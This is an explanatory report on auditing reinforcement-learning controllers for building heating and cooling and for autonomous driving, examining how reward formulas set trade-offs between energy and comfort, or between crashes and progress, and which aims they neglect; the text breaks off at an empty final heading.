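# Auditing learned control systems: what a controller prioritises and what it neglects

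## What it means for a controller to have priorities

A learned controller is software that chooses a system's actions by a rule it acquired from data or simulation. Older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand, such as turning on the heating if the room falls below 20 °C. Researchers have built learned controllers for buildings, robots and road vehicles, and in nearly all of these uses the controller has to balance conflicting aims. For example, a heating system can always save energy by letting the rooms get colder. Auditing such a controller means finding out which aims it favours, at what rate it trades one for another, and which it ignores.

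"Priorities" is shorthand here, since the software doesn't want anything. A controller has priorities in the sense that its choices, across many situations, trade some of one quantity for more of another, and someone with the right access can work out how much. Heating and cooling are a convenient example because both quantities are measured in familiar units. The example also matters in practice, because heating, ventilation and air conditioning take more than 40% of the energy that an average building uses, according to *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023). The same review rates the industry's use of reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of the controllers discussed below, as very low, so much of the evidence comes from simulators.

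### One building, every ten minutes

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. It simulates a group of small houses at a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, with eight separately controlled zones. Every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, the controller receives 84 numbers, including the date and hour, the weather, the power draw, and each zone's temperature, humidity and number of occupants. It returns 16 numbers, a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone (the temperatures at which heating or cooling should start).

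The rule that turns the 84 numbers into the 16 is the controller's policy. The policy is a small neural network whose weights are set by trial and error, through reinforcement learning (RL). At each step, the network outputs setpoints, the simulator computes the resulting temperatures and power draw, and a formula called the reward function scores the step. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make setpoints that led to good scores more likely, and the cycle repeats over many simulated days. The algorithm is designed to maximise the total of all future scores, not just the next one, with each score multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay.

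Developers usually train controllers in a simulator because, as Nagy and colleagues explain, learning from scratch can take years of data, and the people in a real building would not tolerate the experiments. After training, the developer can install the policy alone, and it then runs without the reward function. An auditor who inspects such software will therefore find network weights but no statement of aims.

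### The reward formula and its exchange rate

The standard reward for a building adds up two penalties:

r = −(1 − w)·λP·P − w·λC·D

The reward for one time step, r, is never positive. P is the power the system draws, in watts. D is discomfort, the number of degrees by which the indoor temperature lies outside a comfort range such as 20–26 °C, and is zero inside that range. The comfort weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the energy weight is 1 − w. The constants λP (per watt) and λC (per degree) scale power and discomfort to comparable sizes before weighting.

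*Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024), an open-source testbed for building control, uses this formula by default. Its weight ω applies to energy, so w in this report equals 1 − ω. Ziadi and colleagues follow the same convention and sum D over the eight zones.

The formula contains a price. Suppose the controller can remove one degree of discomfort by drawing some extra power ΔP. The extra power costs (1 − w)·λP·ΔP in reward, and the degree earns back w·λC. The two cancel when

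ΔP = w·λC / ((1 − w)·λP)

and that quantity is the exchange rate, in watts per degree. Three sets of illustrative constants show how it moves.

| Comfort weight w | λP (per watt) | λC (per degree) | One degree is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 W |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 1 | 90,000 W |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 W |

The first and last rows both give comfort and energy "equal weights", but the rates at which they trade energy for a degree of comfort differ tenfold, so the phrase means nothing without the scaling factors. The weight itself is also easy to misread, because the rate depends on w/(1 − w). Raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the rate by nine, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by another eleven. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, a 2018 paper on robot learning, states that the scale of each objective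 affects the trade-off, so anyone who sets weights needs a good method of normalising first.

The constants in the first row are real defaults listed in an older edition of Sinergym's *Rewards* documentation. In the main edition, the maintainers advise users to reset the scaling factors for each building so that the two penalties stay similar in size. This is sensible for training, but it makes the number of watts a degree is worth depend on the building. A large building with a high power draw gets a smaller λP, so each degree is worth more watts under the same nominal weight.

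In the data-centre example in Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, the weights are equal, λP is 0.00005 and λC is 1, which gives a rate of 20,000 W per degree. The best controller they trained drew about 17,200 W on average. Switching off the cooling system would therefore have raised the reward by less than one degree of overheating would have lowered it. As one would expect, the temperature was outside the comfort range by an average of only 0.0009 °C.

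The same controller's average penalty per step is 0.4310, of which energy accounts for about 0.4305 and discomfort for almost nothing. Discomfort's share is so small because the formula penalises it heavily enough that the controller avoids nearly all of it, then saves energy where it can. The shares alone therefore don't show that the controller prioritises only energy. The savings are visible in the room temperatures: the ordinary controller held fixed setpoints of 20 °C and 23 °C, while the learned ones let the rooms drift close to the limit of the 18–27 °C range, because the formula doesn't reward staying in the middle.

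Designers rarely state the rate at which a controller trades one objective against another. Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017) do so in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, where they equate a 1% improvement in comfort with 300 W. Their reward subtracts 1 for every step in which the passenger is not comfortable, and also subtracts an energy term divided by 30,000. One more comfortable step in a hundred therefore gains 0.01 per step on average, the same as saving 300 W (300/30,000). A passenger or a battery engineer can dispute that figure much more easily than a bare weight. Ziadi and colleagues, for instance, give a comfort weight of 0.99 for one of their training runs but no values for the scaling factors, so nobody can calculate from the paper how much energy they treat as equivalent to one degree.

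Often there may be no deliberate trade-off between objectives for an auditor to recover. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) points out that practitioners nearly always choose weights by trial and error, and a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy after retraining. Published reward functions also contain outright design flaws, which auditors address when they read the written objective.

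### What the formula asks for, what the building gets, what people want

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system actually does. An audit can use the same distinctions if it widens the first to include the wishes of everyone affected, not only the designer. The stated objective is found in the reward function and design documents. The realised trade-off is how much of each aim the controller delivers in operation. What the affected people want has to be established separately, because it can't be determined from the reward function or the meter readings.

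The Moroccan houses show that the first two can differ. Ziadi and colleagues trained policies with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the same reward formula, and compared both with a rule-based controller over a simulated year. The rule-based controller used 8,330 kWh, and at least one zone was outside the comfort range 46.6% of the time. PPO used 8,126 kWh and cut that share to 15.4%. SAC used only 6,034 kWh but left at least one zone outside the range 37.8% of the time. They attribute the difference to the algorithms. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which tends to produce cautious behaviour, whereas SAC rewards exploration and so spends more time near the edges of the range. The paper does not report the weight used in this comparison, so readers cannot check that it was the same in both runs. If it was, the reward formula alone was not enough to predict whether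 the trained controller would favour comfort or energy savings.

The realised trade-off also has an exchange rate, in kilowatt-hours per degree-hour (a degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour). A rate of 10,000 W per degree in the formula corresponds to 10 kWh per degree-hour in the records. An auditor can estimate the realised rate directly from measurements in occupied buildings, and it may differ from the rate in the formula.

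### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some controllers are simply worse than others, and no view about priorities can rescue them. Take three invented ones and a year's results for each:

| Controller | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 200 |
| B | 6,500 | 950 |
| C | 7,000 | 1,100 |

In the notation of Mone and colleagues, vᵢ is a controller's score on aim i, and higher is better. One controller dominates another if its vᵢ is at least as high for every i and higher for at least one. B dominates C because it uses less energy and leaves people less uncomfortable. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of controllers that no other controller dominates, which here is A and B.

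Choosing between A and B does require a priority. A uses 1,500 kWh more than B and has 750 fewer degree-hours, a difference of 2 kWh per degree-hour. Anyone who values a degree-hour at more than 2 kWh should prefer A. The "equal weights" in the first row of the earlier table set that value at 10 kWh, which favours A, while those in the last row set it at 1 kWh, which favours B.

A weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose an engineer improves C until it uses 7,400 kWh and causes 700 degree-hours. Nothing dominates C now, but it beats A on the weighted sum only if a degree-hour is worth less than 1.2 kWh, and it beats B only if a degree-hour is worth more than 3.6 kWh, so no weight selects it. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* explains that this happens whenever the front is not convex, and in general nobody can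 guarantee convexity. An auditor should be slow to infer that a designer considered and rejected a middle option, because the training method may never have been able to produce it.

Dominance also depends on which aims are listed. If the original C runs its fan silently at night and A and B do not, adding quiet as a third aim puts C back on the front. Ziadi and colleagues report that both learned controllers dominate the rule-based one. This is right for total energy and time out of range, but it doesn't follow that every household in the eight zones is better off.

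Mone and colleagues built a toy case to illustrate the problem. A simulated submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, and the treasures lie on both sides of the map. Neighbouring controllers on the Pareto front have similar scores but steer the submarine in opposite directions. This difference would matter a great deal if one side were another country's waters, but nobody could detect it from the scores.

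### Five ways to neglect an aim

A neglected priority is an aim that matters to someone the controller affects, but to which the controller gives little or no weight. The reward may have no term for it, a term with a small weight, or a term that measures a poor proxy. The controller may also lack a sensor for the relevant quantity or a means to act on it.

Missing terms are the easiest to find once someone looks for them. Brusey and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward omits fan noise and a clear windscreen. They also tested a controller built to a commercial specification, which kept the simulated passenger comfortable only 5 to 7% of the time, against 67% for the learned controller. They suggest that the manufacturer may have deliberately limited the fan to reduce noise. If so, the commercial controller scored lower for serving an aim that the scoring left out.

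A term with too little weight can be as bad as no term. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) describes an agent penalised for elapsed time and for accelerating forwards or backwards. In all three settings that gave time zero weight, the agent learned to do nothing, because staying still avoids the acceleration penalty. Building controllers can have a milder form of this problem. One built-in reward in the older Sinergym documentation counts comfort only from 9 AM to 7 PM by default, which suits an office unless cleaners work there at night.

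The discount factor also implicitly weights sooner penalties above later ones. Ziadi and colleagues use 0.99 per ten-minute step, so a penalty eleven and a half hours ahead has half its full weight, and one a week ahead has less than a ten-thousandth. A charge that depends on the month's peak demand would have very little weight until it was nearly due.

Designers nearly always use a proxy for comfort and seldom use what occupants report. Nagy and colleagues list the common proxies as a fixed temperature band, the distance from a desired setpoint, and a yes-or-no signal for whether anyone is in the room. Each proxy leaves out some information about comfort. The car-cabin reward, for example, treats a passenger who is slightly too warm and one who is sweltering as equally uncomfortable. Nagy and colleagues also warn that a controller which follows the majority or the mean preference will never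 choose what a minority prefers.

Sensors limit which proxies a designer can use. Ziadi and colleagues left out the Predicted Mean Vote, a comfort index that accounts for humidity and air movement as well as temperature, because their testbed lacks the sensors for it. But a controller doesn't always neglect what it can't sense. Brusey and colleagues defined comfort by "equivalent temperature", which combines air temperature, radiant heat and airflow. No instrument can read it directly in a real car, and their controller never received it as an input. The controller still kept it steady, apparently because the air, interior and outside temperatures carried enough of the same information.

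Lastly, the controller may have no means of correcting a problem. In Campoy-Nieves and colleagues' data-centre example, the building has two zones, but the controller sets one heating and one cooling temperature for both. If one zone ran hot while the other ran cold, no weighting would help.

It is not always clear whether neglect comes from the reward or from the learned policy. In the Moroccan simulation, the worst-served zone under SAC was Zone 6, a 16-square-metre room with eight occupants. It accumulated 10,713 degree-hours of discomfort in the year, against a median of 4,513 across the zones. The reward has a term for Zone 6, the controller observes the zone's temperature and occupancy, and the zone has its own setpoints. Ziadi and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the policy, which failed to anticipate how fast a crowded room heats up. The reward formula is another possible cause,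 because it adds up discomfort by zone and not by person. Zone 6 holds 23% of the occupants but supplies one-eighth of the comfort terms. PPO did far better across all zones with the same type of reward, which lends some support to the policy explanation. Retraining SAC with discomfort counted per person would test whether the formula contributes.

### Who has a stake and what they can see

People with a stake in a building's controller often want different things from it. Occupants want comfort. Whoever pays the bill wants it low, and in a rented office that is often not the occupants. The operator has to answer complaints and keep the equipment running, and Nagy and colleagues note that operators tend to dislike new installations, especially trial-and-error ones. Electricity grid managers would like buildings to shift their demand to match supply. A regulator may have efficiency or health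 rules to enforce.

People also differ in what they can examine. Someone with the reward formula and its constants can compute the intended rate of trade-off, but cannot tell whether the controller follows it. Someone with the trained policy can test how it responds to invented situations, such as a cold snap. Logs of temperatures, setpoints and power show the actual trade-off, but only under conditions that occurred. People with none of these have only their experience of the building.

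Developers normally hold the formula and the policy. Operators are best placed to hold the logs, but even they may have to negotiate for them, because vendors of building management systems do not give customers access to the underlying data streams by default, as Nagy and colleagues report. The bill payer gets a monthly total and the grid operator sees demand at the meter, but neither record includes temperatures. A regulator's access depends on what the law lets it demand. Occupants usually have only their own experience, which is poor evidence about exchange rates, since a cold room feels the same whether the cause is a low comfort weight or a stuck valve. Their experience is better evidence about omissions. For example, someone kept awake by the fan can identify quiet as an aim that is missing from the formula and that temperature logs cannot show.

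## Reading the written objective

A reward function is usually a few lines of arithmetic, so an auditor who obtains it can start with a calculator. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks for this purpose in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning. For ten of these papers, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, mostly by writing to the people who designed it. Most of the checks also work on the reward function of a heating controller, since little in them is specific to cars.

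### Eight checks on driving rewards

Failing any of the first four checks in the table means that the formula has a fault. The other four are warning signs.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving and not a result | 13 of 19 use shaping, 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | Pairs of trips that the formula ranks against human consensus | 7 of the 9 testable focus papers fail |
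| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | All 9 fail |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter to people but have no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One result that counts in two terms | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained car behaved | All 8 whose designers described the process |
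| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rule | 9 of 10 focus papers |

Reward shaping means adding hints about good behaviour to the reward, usually to speed up learning. Some of the driving papers penalised changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane, and one rewarded overtaking. Passengers don't care about these behaviours for their own sake, and each hint is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some shaping methods have been proven to leave the best policy unchanged. None of the eight focus papers that used shaping offered such a guarantee or listed the hints separately from the real objective.

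Legitimate aims can also conflict. For example, a reward for saving fuel might discourage the burst of acceleration that avoids a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that because people do want to save fuel, the trade-off can leave them better off overall if the weights are correct. Staying in the middle of the lane has no comparable value to weigh against a crash.

For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine formulas gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. By their account, the reward adds 1 for every metre of progress and a little for speed, and subtracts 2 for moving fully into another lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores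 501 and the parked car scores 0. A completed trip scores 1,003, so the formula still rewards avoiding a crash, but the penalty for the damage itself is no more than the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the weights or terms of the reward formula until the trained car drove acceptably. The survey found no catastrophic loopholes, such as a car that circles forever to collect progress points, perhaps because the designers would have noticed and patched them during this tuning. A milder case is a racing car that stays in the middle of the track, even where another line would be better, because its formula penalises distance from the centre. A formula tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the designers used.

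### The collision rate a formula tolerates

Only two formulas scored the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better on average.

One of the two trains a car to cross a road junction. Its reward subtracts 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Assume that the crossing is about 0.02 km long and takes 4 seconds, and that the attempt ends after 20 seconds if the car doesn't move. The three possible outcomes then score as follows:

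- Successful crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- Crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked score equally when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

so p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. That means p/(1 − p), about 5.06, successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. Multiplying 5.56 trips by 0.02 km gives 0.11 km per collision. By this formula, a car that crashes every 110 metres is as good as one that never moves, and a car that crashes every 150 metres is better.

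The result also depends on settings outside the formula. In the same junction paper, the time limit is 60 seconds where something blocks the driver's view. The penalty for staying parked then rises from 1 to 3, and if nothing else changes, the break-even point falls to about one crash every 50 metres. Discounting matters less. The paper's factor of 0.99 per step raises the break-even distance from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km. An auditor who doesn't know the time limit cannot do this calculation properly, which is one reason to treat an incomplete description as a warning sign.

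The LeTS-Drive system has the most cautious of the nine formulas, with a break-even point of 1.02 km per collision. This figure is correct, but the published working contains an error. Knox and colleagues print a score of −515.71 for the crash, which is the formula's result for a collision at zero speed. Their stated assumptions imply a speed of 1.35 m/s and a score of −2,341.9, and only that score leads to 1.02 km.

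They estimated the distance that American drivers aged 16 and 17 cover per police-reported collision, then adjusted it for a 37-fold higher risk when drunk. The LeTS-Drive formula tolerates about 2,000 times as many crashes as this estimate for a drunk teenage driver. Police reports miss many minor collisions, which biases the comparison somewhat against the formulas, but hardly by a factor of 2,000. One of the nine formulas was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. To match the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 km per collision, the junction formula would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

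Designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if every crash carries a penalty of 180,000, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the objective should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages during training until it reaches its true value. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper leaves it to later research to show that they work in practice.

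### Four building rewards

In a building, the exchange rate between watts and degrees corresponds to the collision rate. The checks for missing, redundant and shaping terms apply unchanged, and each of the four rewards below has at least one problem that a reader can find without running anything.

The August 2026 reward for the Moroccan houses penalises only air temperature outside 20–26 °C, which Ziadi and colleagues call a standard choice. The testbed lacks the sensors for a richer comfort index, but that explains only part of what the reward omits. The simulated controller already receives each zone's humidity and number of occupants, and the reward uses neither. An empty room at 19 °C is therefore penalised as much as a full one. Because the formula adds up the penalties across zones, eight degrees of overheating in one room carry the same penalty as one degree in each of eight rooms.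 An auditor acting for the person in the hot room would want a term for the worst-served zone.

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, replaced the temperature band with a comfort index called PPD, the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied. They weighted energy and comfort equally and published all the constants:

r = −0.5 × 0.0001 × P − 0.5 × 0.1 × PPD

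The second term applies only when someone is in the building and PPD is above 20%. At 20% the discomfort penalty is zero, and at 21% it is 1.05, the same as the penalty for drawing 21,000 W. Each further percentage point adds as much as another 1,000 W. Training on this formula strongly discourages a controller from letting PPD pass 20% but gives it no incentive to bring PPD any lower, so one occupant in five can be unhappy without any penalty. The threshold is defensible because the designers took it from an industry guideline, but the guideline's limit on acceptable discomfort has become the point at which the controller's incentive to improve comfort ends.

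The energy term of the same reward has a less visible gap. Jang and colleagues define P as the electricity demand of the heating and cooling system, but their simulated building has gas heating coils. If the description is accurate, the reward does not penalise gas use. Two winter days with equal comfort and electricity use would get the same score even if one burned twice as much gas. The bill payer would prefer the day that burned less, so the formula fails a preference-order check.

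A 2020 reward has no measurement from the occupied rooms at all. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, controlled the temperature of the air that a central unit supplies to a three-storey university building. They scored comfort by the gap Δ, in °F, between the supply-air setpoint and the average of the temperatures that occupants had asked for:

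- 1/(Δ + 1) if the gap is 10 °F or less
- −Δ if the gap is larger

The proxy has some justification, because separate units in each zone heat or cool the air further to suit the occupants. But if one of those units fails or runs out of capacity, the comfort score stays the same. The average is also a poor target in a building that contains offices, classrooms, a gymnasium and a cafeteria. If the desired temperature is 64 °F in the gymnasium and 74 °F in the offices, a setpoint near 69 °F gets an almost perfect score but suits neither. The building has no humidity or occupancy sensors, so the designers could not have included those quantities.

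Widening the gap from 0 to 1 °F halves this comfort score, from 1 to 0.5, while widening it from 5 to 10 °F lowers the score by less than 0.08. A controller that has already moved a few degrees from the average therefore loses very little comfort score by moving further to save energy, until the gap passes 10 °F and the score drops from about 0.09 to −10.

The fourth reward comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its weights change with the weather. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, wanted the controller to save energy in mild weather and protect comfort in extreme weather. Their comfort weight, in the notation used here, is

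w = 1 / (1 + exp(β·(|T_out − T_ref| − 17.5)))

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, T_ref is a reference indoor temperature (22.5 °C during the day), and β is −1 in winter and +1 in summer. On a winter day at 10 °C outside, w is 0.007. At 5 °C it is 0.5, and at −2 °C it is 0.999. The nominal priority thus swings from almost all energy to almost all comfort over 12 degrees, which is about the range of outdoor temperatures in their winter test.

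These weights exaggerate the swing, because comfort also appears in the energy term. While the room is inside the comfort range, the energy term equals 1 − E, where E is energy use on a scale from 0 to 1. When a room is too cold in winter, the term becomes E − 1, so heating harder raises the score. Even with w near zero, a controller using 30% of maximum power loses 1.4 points if it lets the room leave the range. The formula therefore has a redundant term, because it counts comfort twice, and a shaping term, because it rewards heating a cold room as a hint about how to act. An auditor who read only w would wrongly conclude that comfort hardly counts in mild weather.

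The formula seems to be wrong for summer. Wang and colleagues write that the comfort weight w rises as it gets hotter outside, but in the printed formula it rises only up to the reference temperature and then falls. It is 0.5 at 40 °C and 0.007 at 45 °C, so comfort would get the least weight in a severe heatwave. Their cooling test could not have exposed the problem, because they ran it in October, when temperatures reached only a little above 25 °C and the weight was still close to 1. The team has published its code, which should show whether the software has the same error.

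The occupancy timetable is also worth checking. One of the two test buildings is a Belgian house for a family of five, and the benchmark simulator that supplies it treats the house as unoccupied from 8 pm to 7 am, when the winter reference temperature is 15 °C. At nine in the evening, a house at 15 °C gets a comfort score of 1.00 and a house at 20 °C gets 0.01. The Moroccan simulation, which also models homes, has 95% of the occupants at home from 5 pm to 10 pm and all of them overnight. A family shown the Belgian schedule could spot the error at once, but they might not notice it from living there, because a house with heavy walls may cool only slightly before morning.

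### Whose comfort the standard index predicts

The PPD index comes from a model that the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger developed in the 1960s. Its inputs are air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and metabolic rate, which is the heat that a person's body produces. From these it calculates the predicted mean vote, or PMV, of a large group of people on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts the vote into a percentage:

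PPD = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

PPD never falls below 5% because, in the model, no temperature pleases everyone. The 20% threshold in Jang and colleagues' reward corresponds to a mean vote of about ±0.85, close to "slightly cool" or "slightly warm".

The best-known criticism concerns metabolic rate. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, measured 16 young women doing light office work. They argued that the standard values describe an average man and may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%. If that is right, the model overestimates how much body heat many women produce and will rate a room as comfortable when they are cold.

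ASHRAE, the engineering society whose comfort standard uses the model, replied that the original experiments included both sexes. Women and men in those experiments preferred the same temperature when they did the same sedentary work in the same clothes. On this view, women complain of cold in offices because they dress for summer while men wear suits.

Both sides can be largely right. Metabolic rate is an input to the model, so the bias comes from the default value, and an auditor can rerun the index with a lower one. Karjalainen's 2012 review, *Thermal comfort and gender*, also helps to reconcile the findings. Most of the studies it covers found no difference between the sexes in the temperature that feels neutral. But women were more likely than men to be dissatisfied in the same conditions, by a ratio of 1.74, and were more sensitive to departures from the optimum, especially towards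 cold. Many learned controllers receive the same reward anywhere inside a comfort range, so they save energy by drifting to its edge. A controller that holds an office at the cold edge will probably leave more women than men uncomfortable, though the middle of the range may suit both.

The evidence on age is thinner. Fanger held that older people prefer the same temperatures as younger ones, because they produce less heat but also lose less through evaporation. *Differences between young adults and elderly in thermal comfort, productivity, and thermal physiology* (Schellen et al., 2010) compared eight younger and eight older adults under the same conditions, and the older group's votes were about half a point cooler. Sixteen people are too few to support a correction factor. But that difference is more than half the distance from neutral to the 20% threshold, so an auditor of a care home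 should ask the residents before accepting the default inputs.

A plain temperature band doesn't avoid the problem. It has no input for metabolic rate because someone has already chosen one range for everybody.

### Rewards and learned behaviour

All these calculations show what the training rewarded. The controller may have learned something different, as the two algorithms in the Moroccan houses suggest. Of the eight focus papers on driving that used shaping, only three reported how well their trained cars scored on the reward. For the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from a bad reward formula or from training that failed to optimise it.

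Knox and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a fault comes from the reward function or from training. The auditor takes a recorded stretch of bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and scores both versions with the reward function. If the bad version scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the fault. If the corrected version scores higher, training missed an improvement that the reward function would have rewarded. In the Moroccan case, the auditor could take a hot day in the crowded Zone 6 under the SAC controller and simulate it again with earlier cooling. To score the two days, the auditor would first have to get the comfort weight and the scaling factors from the developers.

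## Training the same controller with different weights

Rescoring a recorded day, as Knox and colleagues propose, tests one decision at a time. Someone who can rerun the training can measure the whole trade-off with a weight sweep. They train one controller for each of several comfort weights, keep everything else the same, run all the controllers on the same weather, and plot energy against discomfort, with one point per controller.

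The slope between neighbouring points is the realised exchange rate, the extra energy divided by the degree-hours it avoids. An auditor can check that rate against the reward formulas. Let E be energy, C discomfort, and p the price of a degree-hour in the formula. If each controller is the best possible for its own price, neither would score higher by behaving like the other:

E₁ + p₁C₁ ≤ E₂ + p₁C₂ and E₂ + p₂C₂ ≤ E₁ + p₂C₁

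Rearranging gives

p₁ ≤ (E₂ − E₁)/(C₁ − C₂) ≤ p₂

so the measured rate must lie between the two prices. If it doesn't, training missed a better policy, or the formula and the meters measure different things. (The discount factor can also shift the rate a little.)

### What the last degree-hour costs

Papers usually report a single weight, as Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. For their own, unusually thorough sweep, they simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, and trained two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve weights. They repeated each training run with five random seeds to see how much chance affected the results. They also ran model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a plan using a model of the house, at the same twelve weights.

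Their weight multiplies only the discomfort term and can exceed 1. With their published constants, the sweep runs from 80 to 8,000 W per degree. The weight affected energy use mainly between about 200 and 1,600 W per degree. At higher weights, little discomfort remained, and the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour grew about a hundredfold. The inequality above predicts growth on roughly that scale, because the highest weight is a hundred times the lowest.

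Liebeskind and colleagues also trained controllers that treat the comfort range as a hard limit. Instead of using a fixed weight, the training algorithm keeps raising the penalty, up to a cap, for as long as the temperature leaves the range. No controller can always stay within the range, because the house has no cooling and a test can start outside it. In practice, the "hard limit" is therefore a very large penalty. The cap is equivalent to 400,000 W per degree, in a house with a 15 kW heat pump. At the top of the sweep, controllers trained with the hard limit used 7 to 33% more energy than those trained with an ordinary weight. If a design document describes comfort as a constraint, an auditor should therefore ask for the cap.

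### Two buildings and three climates

Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, ran a coarser sweep over more varied conditions. They simulated a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre in the climates of Arizona (hot), New York (mixed) and Washington (cool). For each building they trained the most promising of three algorithms, SAC for the office and TD3 for the data centre, with comfort weights of 25, 50, 75 and 100%, then evaluated the controllers over 20 simulated years.

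Most of the gain in comfort came from raising the comfort weight from 25% to 50%. Raising it from 50% to 75% helped less, although both steps triple the weight on comfort relative to energy. In the cool-climate office, the extra comfort took hardly any more energy, so the controller with the low comfort weight was leaving people uncomfortable while saving almost no energy.

In the hot-climate office and the cool-climate data centre, a weight of 100% gave slightly worse comfort than 75%. Manjavacas and colleagues then tried 95, 97 and 99%, and comfort varied only by hundredths. They conclude that the controllers had reached a physical limit, so the equipment, not the weight, was limiting comfort. This is plausible for the office. In the data centre, however, a rule-based controller using the same equipment kept conditions in range for all but 0.003% of the year. If TD3 levelled off at more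 discomfort than that, its training was the cause.

The office results contain another training failure. The office's comfort range rises from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C between June and September. With equal weights in the New York climate, TD3 left the rooms out of range 33.43% of the time, and those four months make up 33.42% of the year, so it apparently missed the summer range almost completely. SAC also usually kept the rooms below the summer minimum. Overcooling an office in summer uses more electricity and makes the rooms less comfortable, so no choice of weights would reward it. An auditor who saw only the annual share of discomfort might wrongly conclude that the designers had put energy first.

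The paper also defines ω inconsistently. In the printed reward formula, ω is the weight on power, but in the description of the sweep, ω = 1 means comfort only. Anyone who used the printed formula to interpret the sweep's weights would read the sweep backwards.

### Four controllers in one data centre

Before the sweep, Manjavacas and colleagues compared all three algorithms using equal weights on comfort and energy. The table gives the data-centre results in the cool climate. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures, as explained below.

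| Controller | Average power (W) | Time out of range | Average reward | Degree-hours a year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 6,254 | 29.9% | −0.326 | about 230 |
| Rule-based | 6,620 | 0.003% | −0.331 | near 0 |
| SAC | 6,934 | 4.8% | −0.352 | about 90 |
| PPO | 8,036 | 2.0% | −0.406 | about 70 |

The rule-based controller dominates SAC and PPO, because it uses less power than either and is almost never out of range. TD3 uses 5.5% less power than the rule-based controller and has the best reward of the four, but it is out of range for nearly a third of the year.

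The reward figures show how this can happen. The rule-based controller has almost no discomfort, so its penalty is nearly all energy:

0.331 = 0.5 × λP × 6,620

This gives λP = 0.0001, and the other two climates give the same value. It is also the older Sinergym default, which is paired with λC = 1. With those constants, TD3's energy penalty is 0.313, which leaves about 0.013 for discomfort. That corresponds to an average of 0.027 °C outside the range over the whole year, or about 230 degree-hours. TD3 was out of range 29.9% of the time, so when it was out of range, it was typically only about 0.09 °C out.

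Compared with the rule-based controller, TD3 saves 366 W, or about 3,200 kWh a year, and adds 230 degree-hours, which is a saving of about 14 kWh for each added degree-hour. With a comfort weight of 0.50, the formula treats one degree-hour as equal to 10 kWh, so TD3 scores slightly better. With a weight above about 0.58, the rule-based controller would score better. Anyone can calculate this without retraining, because the records list energy and discomfort separately.

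### How the measure changes the ranking

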